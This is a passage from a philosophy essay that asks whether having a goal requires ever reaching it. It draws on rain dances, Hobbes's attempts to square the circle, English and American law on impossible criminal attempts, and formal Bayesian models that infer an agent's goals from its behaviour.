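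Ludwig Wittgenstein used the same kind of reasoning in his remarks on the anthropologist J. G. Frazer. Frazer had described people in Africa who prayed to a "rain king" when the rainy season came. Wittgenstein thought they couldn't really believe he made the rain, or they would have asked him for it in the dry months. The valley people do dance in the dry months, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

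Even "rain" may not describe their goal precisely enough. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown 2019) imagines that Millie says she wants to drink milk but doesn't touch the spoiled milk in her refrigerator. The paper argues that she does want to drink milk, but has no desire that spoiled milk would satisfy. Similarly, if the valley people would refuse to dance when they expected the spirit to send a flood, a flood would not count as success, even though it would be rain.

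### Bennett's unity condition

In *Cognitive ethology* (1983), Bennett builds an account of belief and desire on a broader theory of goals. He says, roughly, that an animal with a certain goal does whatever it registers as a way of reaching that goal, if it is physically able to. "Registering" is his term for a broad class of states that includes belief and simpler states like it. He refers to what the animal registers, rather than to what would in fact work, because an animal may have no information that an action would bring it food. For example, Bennett could arrange to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, but even an animal whose goal was food wouldn't do this unless something informed it of the arrangement.

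Bennett sometimes writes as though animals register only facts, and it isn't a fact that dancing will bring rain. But he also writes of what a situation "registers as being", which allows for mistakes. In this sense, the dancers register dancing as a way to get rain.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett also argues that a goal is genuine only if it unites a range of behaviour that no single mechanical description covers. A thermostat fails this condition because a single mechanism, a switch that closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F, explains everything it does. One could still say that it wants the room to be at 68 °F and thinks that closing the switch will help. A predator that finds rabbits by sight, smell or sound, and catches them by running, digging or keeping still, probably meets the condition. A chameleon doesn't, if one simple link between the position of a fly and the movement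 of its tongue explains every catch.

His reason is that goals are worth mentioning only if they help explain something. Physiologists might explain each of the predator's movements separately without seeing anything they have in common. Someone who knows that it wants rabbits can predict that it will go after the next one somehow.

Taken alone, the rain dance might not pass this test. If the villagers performed the same steps whenever the midsummer sun rose behind a certain rock, an account of their behavior would need to mention only the sunrise and the steps. Their other actions make rain a genuine goal. They leave food on the hill, replace the drummers after a bad year, invite a famous singer from the next valley, and scold children for whistling, which they think offends the spirit. These actions belong together because the villagers expect all of them to help bring rain. None of them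 works, but Bennett's condition requires variety in the attempts and doesn't require any of them to succeed.

Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still be trying to catch them. Bennett replied that if one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, we have little intuitive reason to credit the creature with thoughts and wants. If many different clues trigger the movement, the creature meets his condition after all. The reply is more convincing about thoughts than about goals. Even if a homing torpedo steers by a single mechanism, it is natural to say that its goal is to hit the ship.

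Bennett also requires the variety to be more than a coincidence. He imagines Joe, who hates about forty cities for forty different reasons. They happen to be the only cities he knows whose governments have a ward system, but that is no reason to expect him to hate another city with one. If an animal's ways of getting food had likewise come together by accident, nobody could use them to predict another. Evolution can connect them, and so can learning, because an animal that learns from experience will drop methods that fail and adopt ones that work.

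If the villagers dance because they want rain, and they learn from experience, they should eventually notice that dancing doesn't work and stop. Since they don't stop, an observer might suspect that they really dance for company. But they may have an explanation for each failure, such as a child whistling. If they sincerely believe it, they should try harder to prevent whistling, and the observer can check whether they do.

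### Failing with true beliefs

Suppose that dancing usually did bring rain, as the villagers think, but a freak wind blew the clouds away each time they danced. All their beliefs would be true, and they would still get no rain. Stalnaker's definition allows for this, because dancing would still *tend* to bring rain. Whyte's theory has more trouble, because on his account true beliefs guarantee success. In Nanay's example, someone goes to get cookies from a kitchen cupboard that is locked. The cookies are there, but the person has no belief about the lock.

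Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. That belief is false in the cookie case, so the case no longer shows that true beliefs can fail to guarantee success. Nanay replied that people often try things that they think merely have a chance of working, so they don't need to believe that nothing will stop them. Defining the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success when added to the others would make the theory true by definition. Tugby made a similar complaint about Woodfield's use of obstacles.

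Shojaeenejad therefore replaces the guarantee with an increase in the chance of success, an idea borrowed from Nanay. This makes conditional success much weaker, because it requires only that the behaviour would improve the odds if the agent's beliefs were true. Suppose the villagers believe only that dancing raises the chance of rain within three days from 5 to 10 per cent, and they are right. They would still fail nine times in ten. If each year's result were independent, a village that danced ten times would have about a 35 per cent chance of failing every time. An agent could thus have only true beliefs and still never reach its goal.

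An agent can also succeed by luck when its belief is false. Suppose a storm happened to break after the hundredth dance. The dancers would have their rain, but on Papineau's version of the theory their belief would still be false, because its truth depends on whether actions of that kind would succeed in general. The storm would also satisfy the requirement that a system must have reached its goal at least once, yet it wouldn't give the first ninety-nine dances a goal they had lacked. This counts heavily against that requirement.

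Lack of ability is harder to deal with. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described a patient with a damaged cerebellum who spills the water whenever they lift a glass to drink. If the patient knows this is likely, their beliefs are true, but lifting the glass still doesn't tend to get water to their mouth. If they have even a small chance of succeeding, lifting the glass at least improves their odds of drinking. If they are certain to fail, know it, and lift the glass only because a doctor asked them to, it is no longer clear that drinking is their goal.

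Galen Strawson's imaginary "Weather Watchers" have feelings about the weather but can't act, and they might long for rain as much as the dancers do. One could say that they would bring rain if they were able to, but Milligan warns in *Whimsical Desires* that if the conditions for a disposition can be that broad, anyone with a desire trivially has a matching disposition. The Weather Watchers are a good counterexample to Stalnaker's definition of desire. They are a weaker counterexample to a similar condition on goals, because a goal is what behaviour is directed at, and they have no behaviour.

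### How much an agent must get right

Donald Davidson approached beliefs and desires by asking how someone could interpret a stranger. A visitor to the valley has to work out what the people believe, what they want and what their words mean, all at once. If the visitor can attribute any number of false beliefs to them, every explanation of the dance will fit. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the visitor assumes that the people are right about most things, by the visitor's own standards, and that their actions mostly make sense given their beliefs and desires. He thought this assumption was necessary because people who were wrong about almost everything would not have beliefs that anyone could identify.

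Davidson did not say that an agent must reach many of its goals. In *Mental Events* (1970), he wrote that we try to find a person consistent, a believer of truths and a lover of the good. This covers what people want, but not whether they get it. A requirement about goals has to be derived, perhaps as follows:

1. An agent that others can interpret has mostly true beliefs and mostly acts sensibly in light of them.
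2. Sensible actions based on true beliefs usually succeed.
3. An agent that others can interpret therefore reaches many of its goals.

The second premise holds only for agents with reasonable luck and ability, and it isn't part of the principle of charity. A person who can move only their eyes may have as many true beliefs as anyone else but reach few of their goals. We can still interpret them if they spell out words with their eye movements, but then they are repeatedly succeeding at spelling words. The first premise also has a gap, because someone could be right about thousands of trivial matters and wrong about the few on which their actions depend.

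The conclusion fits the valley well. The dancers find the dancing ground, keep time with the drums and put their feet where they mean to. If they also failed at most of these things, a visitor would see people stumbling about and have no reason to think they were dancing, let alone dancing for rain. But the requirement applies to an agent's goals taken together, so an agent could meet it without ever reaching a particular one. Okasha's claim that too many lapses would make a person's aims impossible to identify is closer to this requirement than anything in the principle of charity.

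Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about a person's beliefs. Someone who extends this view to goals can treat the derived requirement as a condition for having them, but someone who thinks that the Weather Watchers have desires nobody could detect will treat it only as advice for observers. The requirement also has a narrow scope, because Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs. For animals, Bennett's assumptions about perception and slowly changing desires serve much the same purpose.

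### Goals represented inside the agent

Andrew Woodfield and Frederick Adams defended views on which an agent can have a goal without ever reaching it, because the goal is represented inside the agent. For Woodfield, a goal in the central cases is the object of a desire. Behaviour has rain as its goal, for example, when it comes from wanting rain and believing that the behaviour will help bring it. He extended this account to other systems whose inner states are enough like beliefs and desires. For Adams, a system with a goal must represent the goal state internally, get feedback about its present state, and make corrections that reduce the difference between the two. Many psychologists also think of goals as mental representations. Malle and Knobe (2001), for instance, treat both desires and intentions as states that represent what a person favours.

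Woodfield can easily explain the rain dance. The villagers think of rain, and their desire for it moves them to dance, so rain is their goal whether or not it ever falls. He can also explain why Stalnaker's condition usually holds. The villagers want rain and have chosen an action they think will produce it, so the dance would tend to bring rain if their beliefs were true.

The view is harder to apply to simple systems. A root that grows around a stone towards water doesn't obviously represent anything. Defenders of the view could deny that roots have goals, as Bennett does for thermostats. They could instead count any inner state that guides growth or movement as a representation, but then calling it one adds little to a description of what the root does.

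Bennett also suggests that the things a more complex animal does because it thinks they will lead to food may have no significant neural feature in common. If so, there may be no single inner state that represents food, even though food is clearly one of the animal's goals.

The other objection is that we still need to explain what makes the inner state that sends the villagers to the dancing ground represent rain, rather than a grey sky, wet soil or the spirit's favour. Several explanations again rely on success. Papineau appeals to the results that selection favoured, Whyte to whatever would end a desire and reinforce the behaviour that led to it, and Davidson to an interpretation on which the villagers are mostly right.

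Perception offers a way to avoid this. Stalnaker added to his account that a belief also carries information, because under optimal conditions a person has it only if it is true. The sight of rain every winter regularly puts the villagers in a certain state. That may be enough to make the state about rain, even if they have never obtained rain by trying. But someone emptying buckets from a roof could put them in the same state, so Stalnaker has to explain why the state is about rain alone and not about either rain or water from buckets. He could say that conditions are not optimal when someone is emptying buckets from a roof. But if "optimal" conditions are those in which perception does what it is for, this explanation relies on a function, and many accounts of function require past success.

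That would be a success of perception, not of the dance. Suppose the winter rains also stopped, and a child grew up in the valley without ever seeing rain. The child could learn the word from older people, join the dance, and be dancing for rain as much as they were. The child's goal would depend on other people having encountered rain, but not on anyone having made it fall.

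## Impossible goals in thought experiments and in law

Rain falls on the dancers' valley every winter, so their goal is at least possible. Some people pursue impossible goals. In *De corpore* (1655), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes published a supposed method for squaring the circle. This means using only an unmarked ruler and a compass to draw, in a finite number of steps, a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. He retracted that proof but produced others, and quarrelled over them with the mathematician John Wallis into the 1670s. No such method exists, though nobody proved this until 1882. Even so, squaring the circle seems to have been Hobbes's goal.

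### Three kinds of impossibility

An explorer who looks for the fountain of youth seeks something that doesn't exist. An inventor who tries to build a perpetual motion machine, meant to do work forever without fuel, is attempting something the laws of physics rule out. Hobbes tried to square the circle with compass and straightedge, which is mathematically impossible, so no change in the world's contents or its physical laws would have helped him.

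The explorer poses little problem for a success requirement. Like the scientists searching for a non-existent element, she might have succeeded if she had been right about what exists. For the inventor, we have to suppose different laws of physics, and it matters which ones, because his wheel would turn forever under some laws and melt under others. We can choose laws that make his own theory true. If he thinks the weights on one side of the wheel always outpull those on the other, we can suppose laws under which they do. This is conditional success in which the beliefs we suppose to be true include some about physics.

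Nothing similar works for Hobbes. Given a line one unit long, a ruler and compass can produce only lengths calculated from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length solves an equation built from whole numbers and powers of *x*, as √2 solves *x*² − 2 = 0. A circle with a radius of 1 has an area of π, so a square with the same area needs sides of length √π. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π solves no equation of this kind, so √π doesn't either.

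Squaring the circle with compass and straightedge is impossible. Neither Hobbes nor any of his ancestors ever did it, so neither learning nor selection could have favoured a behaviour because it led to that result. We also can't describe any conditions in which his drawing would have succeeded. That makes squaring the circle a harder test than a missing mouse or a dry stream, where success was possible in other conditions.

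### If the impossible had happened

On the standard theory of counterfactuals, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the possible worlds most like ours where A happens. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. If A is impossible, it happens in no possible world, so there is no world where A happens and C doesn't, and the statement counts as true whatever C is. Squaring the circle is impossible, so the theory counts it as true that if Hobbes had done it he would have told Wallis, and also that he would have kept it from Wallis.

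This defeats the counterfactual accounts of goals. On Woodfield's account, a behaviour's goal is what it would have ended in without certain obstacles. Hobbes's obstacle was a fact about π. Without that fact, his drawing would have ended in a squared circle, but it would also have ended in a cure for gout. Stalnaker's definition of desire has the same problem, because Hobbes's beliefs about his construction could not all have been true. If they had been, his drawing would have tended to bring about anything, so the definition implies that he wanted everything.

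One repair is to allow impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. Daniel Nolan, who defended this approach in 1997, gave the example that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. That sounds true, and the claim that they would have cared sounds false. Nolan can accept both judgments, because in the impossible worlds most like ours, the children have more pressing worries. Timothy Williamson defends the standard theory and attributes such judgments to a rule of thumb that is reliable only when the supposition is possible.

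Even if Nolan is right, we still need a way to tell which impossible worlds are closest. In one, Hobbes's pencil marks yield a square equal in area to the circle. In another, the same marks yield the edge of a cube with twice the volume of a given cube, which is also impossible with a compass and straightedge. It would be circular to prefer the first world because Hobbes was trying to square the circle. A better reason is that his written argument is about a circle. If we treat its faulty steps as correct and change as little else as possible, we reach his conclusion, not one about cubes.

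That may well pick out the right goal, but it relies on what Hobbes's words and thoughts were about. We need to know what they were about before we can choose the world in which he succeeds, so his success there can't explain it.

The two goals can also be told apart without impossible worlds. If a circle-squarer learns that her square is slightly too big, she looks for a smaller one, and if she learns that it is slightly too small, she looks for a larger one. Someone trying to double a cube would ignore both facts. All of these events are possible, and together they identify her target as a square with sides of exactly √π, because her corrections change direction there. Unlike the heater's thermostat, which would stop at its setting, she would never stop there, because a geometer who overlooked no errors would reject every square she drew. A reductionist could use this pattern of rejections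 to identify her goal, but the pattern isn't success, even under supposed conditions.

### Was the real goal a possible one?

A defender of a success requirement can instead deny that anyone has an impossible goal. Perhaps the circle-squarer really wants a square that is very nearly right. For a circle with a radius of one metre, someone with a ruler and compass can construct a square with an area of 355/113 square metres, very close to the circle's area of π. Its sides would be too long by about 75 millionths of a millimetre, far less than the width of a pencil line.

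In *Are Impossible Goals Rational?*, Cíntora (2006) argues against the philosophers Larry Laudan and Robert Nozick that it can be rational to pursue a valuable but impossible goal if one can keep approaching it without a known limit. For example, a judge who aims at perfect fairness may be content to become a little fairer each year. But if the judge aimed only to become fairer, that goal would be achievable, and so not the kind Cíntora defends. The judge also uses the ideal of perfect fairness to decide which changes count as progress.

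Imagine a geometer who rejects every approximation. She says that the square with an area of 355/113 is the wrong size, and that a construction using a special curve, like the one the Greek mathematician Dinostratus used in the fourth century BCE, breaks the rules. She won't publish a false proof that would make her famous, so she isn't after fame. She is heartbroken when a friend explains Lindemann's theorem, whereas someone who only wanted to know whether it could be done would have an answer. She would even refuse a drug that made her feel she had succeeded.

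A defender could always suggest another substitute goal for someone trying to square the circle, such as having tried. But she has to be trying to do something, and the obvious description of it is squaring the circle. The defence began as a claim about what such people really want. If it would stand even when they reject every substitute, it has become a decision never to call an impossible goal a goal.

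On another version, she does have the impossible goal, but she also has successes along the way. She draws the lines and bisects the angles she means to. She might also repeat a construction by Hippocrates of Chios, who used ruler and compass to draw a straight-sided figure exactly equal in area to a certain crescent. His result gave later geometers some hope of doing the same for the circle. Successes like these easily satisfy the holistic requirement that an agent reach enough of its goals. But they don't show which impossible goal she has, because someone trying to double the cube also bisects angles.

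She wants a figure that is square, equal in area to the circle, and drawn with ruler and compass. Geometers can meet any two of these conditions, but not all three. They can draw a square of the right area using special curves, and with ruler and compass they can draw squares of other areas or a second circle of the same area. The most defensible success requirement for this case is therefore the one suggested for the desire to stand on the Moon, which applies to the concepts that make up a goal and not to the goal itself.

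### Trying to do what one believes impossible

Hobbes thought his goal was possible. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who thought it impossible could still have intended it. In 1962 Irving Thalberg described a lifeguard who tries to revive a swimmer while firmly, though wrongly, believing that the swimmer has drowned. If the lifeguard intends to save the swimmer, the case counts against conditional success even though the rescue is possible, because the attempt would fail if all the lifeguard's beliefs were true.

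Others hold that what people believe limits what they can intend. Robert Audi argued that people intend only what they think probable, and Alfred Mele considered the weaker condition that they must not think it improbable. Fred Adams, who defended goals as inner representations, objected that without some such limit, nothing determines what a person is attempting, so someone could try to fly across the Atlantic by typing.

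Ludwig (1995), in *Trying the Impossible*, replied to Adams with a scene from a short story by Lawrence Sargent Hall. As the tide covers a rock off the coast of Maine, a fisherman stranded there wedges his legs into a crevice and holds his son on his shoulders. On Ludwig's reading, the fisherman knows they will both drown but is still trying to save the boy. He argues that saying the man only wants to prolong the boy's life, or is deluded or irrational, would explain the case away. But the story is less clear than Ludwig suggests. The fisherman tells his son to kick off his boots and swim for the island if he falls, which sounds as if he thinks there might be a chance.

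In Ludwig's other main example, an office worker who has never played softball is sure that she can't hit a ball 50 metres. A friend keeps saying that she could if she tried, so she swings as hard as she can to prove the friend wrong, and the ball goes 55 metres. She was trying to hit it 50 metres, since a feeble swing would have proved nothing. Trying usually has a point only because it may succeed, but Ludwig thinks this is a fact about our reasons for trying, not about what trying is.

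The example also counts against the idea that a goal is whatever would satisfy the agent. The worker would rather be right, so a long hit would disappoint her. Yet she directs her grip, stance and the force of her swing toward a long hit.

On Adams's view, an activity is an attempt at an outcome if an intention to bring about that outcome causes the activity in the right way, and the person doesn't believe the activity has no chance of working. Ludwig argues these conditions are not sufficient. Someone could intend to hit a ball 50 metres, have no view about whether holding the bat still might do it, and hold the bat still. That wouldn't be an attempt to hit the ball 50 metres.

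Ludwig's own account starts with a comparison to wrenches. A defective wrench is still a wrench if small changes would make it work, but a steel ball from the same factory isn't one. Similarly, an activity can count as an attempt if it would succeed in a world close enough to the world as the agent believes it to be. Someone who believes a car's battery is flat can still try to start the car by turning the key, provided they have some reason to try. They probably can't if they believe the car has no engine. Ludwig adds that a better option rules out a much worse one. If a friend challenges someone to try to end world hunger, sending $30 to UNICEF can count as trying, but making coffee can't, because the donation would work in a much closer world.

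This is a weak success requirement. The agent needs to succeed only in some world close to the one she believes she is in, not in that world itself or in the actual one. The requirement handles the battery and softball cases well. But if a geometer accepts Lindemann's theorem and goes on drawing, there is no possible world in which she succeeds. Ludwig would have to say that she isn't really trying, or else measure distances between impossible worlds, which raises difficulties of its own.

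Both sides appeal to what sounds right, so Buckwalter, Rose and Turri surveyed non-philosophers in *Impossible Intentions*. In their first experiment, 540 participants each read one of five stories, including versions of the lifeguard and flat-battery cases. The character in each story said that an action was either possible or impossible, then said "I will" do it. Participants rated their agreement that the character intended the action on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.32 when the character thought the action was possible and 5.25 when the character thought it was impossible.

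The later experiments used the story closest to the circle-squarer's. In it, Sabrina believes the laws of mathematics make a certain proof impossible to solve, but she says she will solve it because there is a large prize.

| Sabrina believes it is impossible | Participants who said she intends to solve it |
|---|---|
| Choice between "does intend" and "does not intend" | 62 of 66 (94%) |
| Choice between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends" | 32 of 69 (46%) |
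| The same choice, after reading that she dropped all her other work for the proof | 49 of 60 (82%) |

The drop to 46 per cent suggests that many people were at first repeating Sabrina's description of herself. The recovery to 82 per cent suggests that they will credit her with the intention once her behaviour supports it. But a person who secretly thought there was a chance would also give up all her other work. Buckwalter and colleagues excluded participants who didn't answer that Sabrina believed the proof impossible, and they acknowledge that people find it hard to accept that anything is completely impossible. Their results make it difficult to say that the ordinary concept of intention forbids impossible aims, but they don't show what makes Sabrina's work directed at that proof.

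### Attempting an impossible crime

Courts have had to decide similar questions in criminal cases. In 1857 an English court quashed the conviction of a man who had entered a house to steal certain goods that were no longer there. Chief Justice Cockburn reasoned that an act is an attempt only if it would have amounted to the crime had it succeeded. Seven years later he and his colleagues applied the same reasoning to a pickpocket who had put his hand into an empty pocket. Later judges rejected that decision but gave no reasons.

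In *Haughton v Smith* (1973), the House of Lords returned to Cockburn's reasoning. Police had stopped a van of stolen corned beef, then let it continue with officers hidden inside. Roger Smith met the van and helped to dispose of the load. The prosecution accepted that the beef had legally ceased to be stolen when the police took charge of it, so they charged him only with attempting to handle stolen goods. The Lords held that he was not guilty of the attempt.

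The judges did not doubt what Smith was trying to do. Lord Hailsham stated that Smith intended to commit the crime, and Lord Reid complained that the prosecution's theory "confuses attempt with intent". Smith had done everything he planned, but he could take no step towards a crime that was impossible to commit. Lord Morris thought that a conviction would punish him merely for a guilty intention. The judges required a possible crime for an attempt in law, but they assumed that a person can intend an impossible one. The acquittal is therefore no evidence that a goal must be reachable.

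The Lords treated inadequate tools differently. A burglar whose crowbar is too weak for the door has attempted burglary, Reid said, because better equipment would have made the crime possible. A man who stabs a corpse, thinking it is his sleeping enemy, has not attempted murder. The distinction may have suited the law, but it doesn't seem to reflect a difference in goals. The stabbing would have been murder if the victim had been alive, just as the door would have opened if the crowbar had been stronger.

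Parliament replaced this rule with the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*. A person who intends to commit an offence, and does something "more than merely preparatory" towards it, is now guilty of an attempt even if the facts make the offence impossible. Under a further clause, a court must treat a person as having had a criminal intention if they would have had one had the facts been as they believed. This closely resembles conditional success, except that the clause concerns which intention a person has, not whether they would have carried it out.

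In *Anderton v Ryan* (1985), the House of Lords acquitted a woman who had bought a cheap video recorder believing it was stolen. The case was decided on the assumption that it was not, and the Lords reasoned that her act was objectively innocent. They overruled that decision a year later in *R v Shivpuri* (1986). Shivpuri had agreed to receive a suitcase and pass on the packages inside for £1,000. He believed the packages held smuggled heroin or cannabis, but they held snuff or a similar harmless powder. The Lords upheld his convictions for attempt.

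Lord Bridge, who had written one of the main opinions in the earlier case, now thought the idea of an objectively innocent act was useless here, because any attempt that ends without a crime is innocent if one ignores what the person meant to do. For example, stabbing a pillow is attempted murder if the attacker mistakes it for an enemy, but not if the attacker knows it is a pillow.

Lawyers had also proposed a legal version of redescribing the goal, in which Mrs Ryan's dominant intention was perhaps to get a cheap recorder and her belief that it was stolen was incidental. This is convincing as an account of her goal, because she would presumably have bought the recorder just as gladly if someone had told her it wasn't stolen. By contrast, a man might mean to steal his neighbour's umbrella from a stand but take his own by mistake. If someone told him the truth, he would put it back and look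 for his neighbour's.

Bridge rejected the proposal partly because juries would have no clear test for a dominant intention. He also noted that if the recorder had really been stolen, and Mrs Ryan had known it, her interest in the price would have been no defence. That is a good legal argument, but it shows that criminal intent covers more than a person's goals, since someone can be guilty of knowingly handling stolen goods without caring whether they are stolen. Lord Hailsham still maintained that Mrs Ryan had intended only to buy the recorder cheaply, so that only the further clause of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* could make her guilty. If he was right, the law treated her as having an intention that she didn't have.

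American law shows even more clearly that the rules serve other purposes. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), adopted in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, bases liability for impossible attempts on what defendants believed, on the ground that their state of mind shows how dangerous they are. It also allows a judge to reduce the charge, or in extreme cases dismiss it, when the method was so unlikely to work that neither the act nor the person was a real danger. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt* likewise covers conduct that would be a crime if the circumstances were as the person believes. The jury instructions from New Jersey Courts instead use the test of what a reasonable person would have believed. The two states may treat someone who sticks pins in a doll to kill a neighbour differently, but that person wants the neighbour dead in both.

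The umbrella thief and the attacker in the English cases attempted crimes that were possible as they conceived them. The attempts look logically impossible because nobody can steal their own umbrella or murder a corpse, but the thief meant to take his neighbour's umbrella and the attacker meant to kill a living enemy. The thief would have succeeded if the umbrella had been his neighbour's, and the attacker would have succeeded if his enemy had still been alive. Hobbes's goal, by contrast, was impossible exactly as he conceived it. A legal parallel would need a crime that nobody could commit whatever the facts, and legislatures have little reason to prohibit one.

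## Formal models that infer goals from behaviour

The judges who acquitted Roger Smith did not doubt what he was trying to do, even though the crime he intended was impossible. People make judgments like this all the time, usually without being able to say how. Philosophers, and more recently computer scientists, have tried to describe the reasoning in enough detail for a machine to follow it.

### Predicting a player who always loses

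Much of this work starts from the intentional stance, which Daniel Dennett (1981) describes in *True Believers* as a way of predicting what something will do. We work out what a rational agent in the thing's place ought to believe and want, then predict that it will do whatever furthers those goals in the light of those beliefs. Dennett compares this with calculating the thing's behaviour from its physical make-up, and with assuming that it will work as designed, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing what is inside.

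Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires really does have them. On this view, an agent can have a goal it never reaches, as long as the observer's predictions succeed. Suppose a woman plays chess against a grandmaster every week and always loses. If we assume she wants to win, we can predict that she will recapture when she loses a piece and move her queen when the grandmaster threatens it. If we assume she wants to lose, we should expect her to leave the queen where it is. When the first predictions keep coming true, we have good reason to say she is playing to win, and her losses don't count against this.

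Dennett advises us to start by assuming perfect rationality and then revise downward, but he sets aside the difficult question of how to revise. Stephen Stich, in a paper reprinted in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, thought that much of Dennett's view was close to the truth but wanted to remove its "infatuation with idealized rationality". Mathematical versions of the view partly meet this complaint, because they include a number for how far an agent falls short of perfect rationality.

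### Ten steps towards a locked door

The most common version is the noisy-rational model, which assumes that an agent usually chooses the better action but sometimes makes mistakes, and that large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The probability of an action *a* is proportional to exp(β*Q*(*a*)), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's value for the goal, such as how much it improves the chance of success, and β is the agent's reliability. Dividing by the sum of this quantity over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to 1.

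A man in a room can step either towards the door or away from it. He takes nine steps towards it and one away. The door is locked and never opens. Does he want to get out?

Let a step towards the door be worth one unit more than a step away. If β is about 2.2, a man who wants to get out will step towards the door with probability 0.9. A man wandering at random will do so with probability 0.5. Each step towards the door therefore favours the goal by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and the step away counts against it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Multiplying these together gives

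1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 40

The ten steps are about 40 times as likely if he wants to get out as if he is wandering. An observer who started with even odds should now be almost 98 per cent sure that he wants to get out. An observer who started out thinking that wandering was 100 times more likely should still think it more likely, but with much less confidence.

Nobody reaches a goal in this example. The best argument for the frequency requirement relied on the premise that behaviour points to an end only if observers have seen such behaviour reach it, and the calculation shows how that premise can be false. A defender might reply that the observer has seen other people leave rooms by walking to doors, but the observer could have learned what doors are for from a building plan.

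The strength of the evidence depends on how reliable the observer takes the man to be:

| Chance that he steps towards the door, if he wants to get out | β | Odds in favour of the goal after the ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 40 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | Infinite | Zero |

At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, so knowing its goal doesn't help predict its actions. At the other extreme, an observer who expects no mistakes will conclude that the man doesn't want to leave if he takes a single step backward. Observers have to expect some mistakes to recognise the goals of fallible agents.

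It is also easier to tell a goal from random wandering than from another goal. Suppose there is a bed and a glass of water on the other side of the door. A man who wants the bed and a man who wants the water will both step towards the door with probability 0.9, so seeing a step does not change the odds between the two goals. Seeing more steps would not help, just as watching Scheffler's cat crouch for longer would not tell us what it hoped to catch. The observer needs a situation in which the two goals favour different actions, such as a room that also has a tap in the corner.

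A clockwork toy that rolls towards the door and slips back one time in ten would also produce this record. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and others published a method for estimating whether a system is an agent with a goal or "just a device". The obvious test here is to turn both the man and the toy round. The man will turn back towards the door, which is the plasticity that Nagel looked for, while the toy will roll into the opposite wall.

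### What the man believes about the door

The calculation assumed that a step towards the door is worth more than a step away. But the door is locked, and the man cannot open it. If we calculate value from the true state of the world, both steps are worth the same. The model then gives each a probability of 0.5 for any β, and the odds drop from 40:1 to 1:1.

The models can still infer the man's goal if they calculate value from his beliefs. He thinks the door will open, so walking towards it improves his chances as he sees them. This is conditional success in mathematical form, and it has the same weakness as Stalnaker's definition, because the observer has to work out the man's beliefs as well as his goal.

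In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe an observer who attributes to a system both a goal and a world in which the system takes itself to be acting. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that world. The actual world doesn't affect whether the attribution is permissible, so the observer can attribute to a system the goal of opening a door even if the door is locked.

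The drawback is that almost any behaviour can be explained by some goal. McGregor and colleagues prove that for any behaviour without randomness, there is some combination of goal and imagined world that makes that behaviour the only best one. Their proof gives the system the peculiar belief that doing anything else would end all hope of success. A stone on a hillside would then be staying put because it believes that the slightest movement would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such explanations are ever useful, and they acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet rank better attributions above worse ones. Papineau complained that success semantics tried to solve one equation with two unknowns, and their theorem shows that such an equation can have many solutions.

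McGregor and colleagues also show that, in their framework, an agent that wants to succeed at least once but can't tell whether it has should act as though it hasn't. Suppose a castaway needs only one ship to notice a signal fire. A ship has just passed and its crew probably saw the smoke, but the castaway can't tell. If the crew saw it, help is coming whatever the castaway does next. The next decision matters only if they missed it, so the castaway should plan as though they did. Such an agent will behave the same way whether it has already reached its goal or has failed every time, and an observer who sees only its behaviour cannot tell which.

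Impossible goals are harder to represent. McGregor and colleagues note that their framework can't distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. It represents success as a signal that follows certain actions in the imagined world. We could say that Hobbes imagines a world in which the signal follows his drawing, but nothing in the mathematics would determine whether the signal meant that he had squared a circle or doubled a cube.

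### Failed plans in a maze

In the noisy-rational model, each mistake is a separate slip, like pressing the wrong key. People also often fail because they don't think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modelled this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their simulated agent searches for a plan until it reaches a limit on effort, which varies at random. It then carries out the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when it reaches the end of that plan.

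Their program infers an agent's goal by keeping a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. Whenever the agent acts, the program extends the guesses, gives more weight to those that fit the action and discards those that fit badly.

One of their tests uses a maze with three coloured gems, several keys and several locked doors. Each key opens one door and is then used up. In one run the agent wants the blue gem, which it can reach only by first collecting two keys at the bottom of the maze. Instead it picks up a different key and uses it on the nearest door in the way, after which it can never get the gem. When the agent picked up the key, the program treated all three gems as possible goals. It ruled out the red gem when the agent walked past the door to it, and settled on the blue one when the agent opened the wrong door. Opening that door made the goal unreachable, but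 it was also the best evidence of the goal, because it made sense only as a step towards the blue gem.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a well-known family of earlier methods for recognising plans assumes that goals are always achievable, so these methods cannot identify a likely goal after an irreversible failure. Their designers in effect made success a requirement for having a goal.

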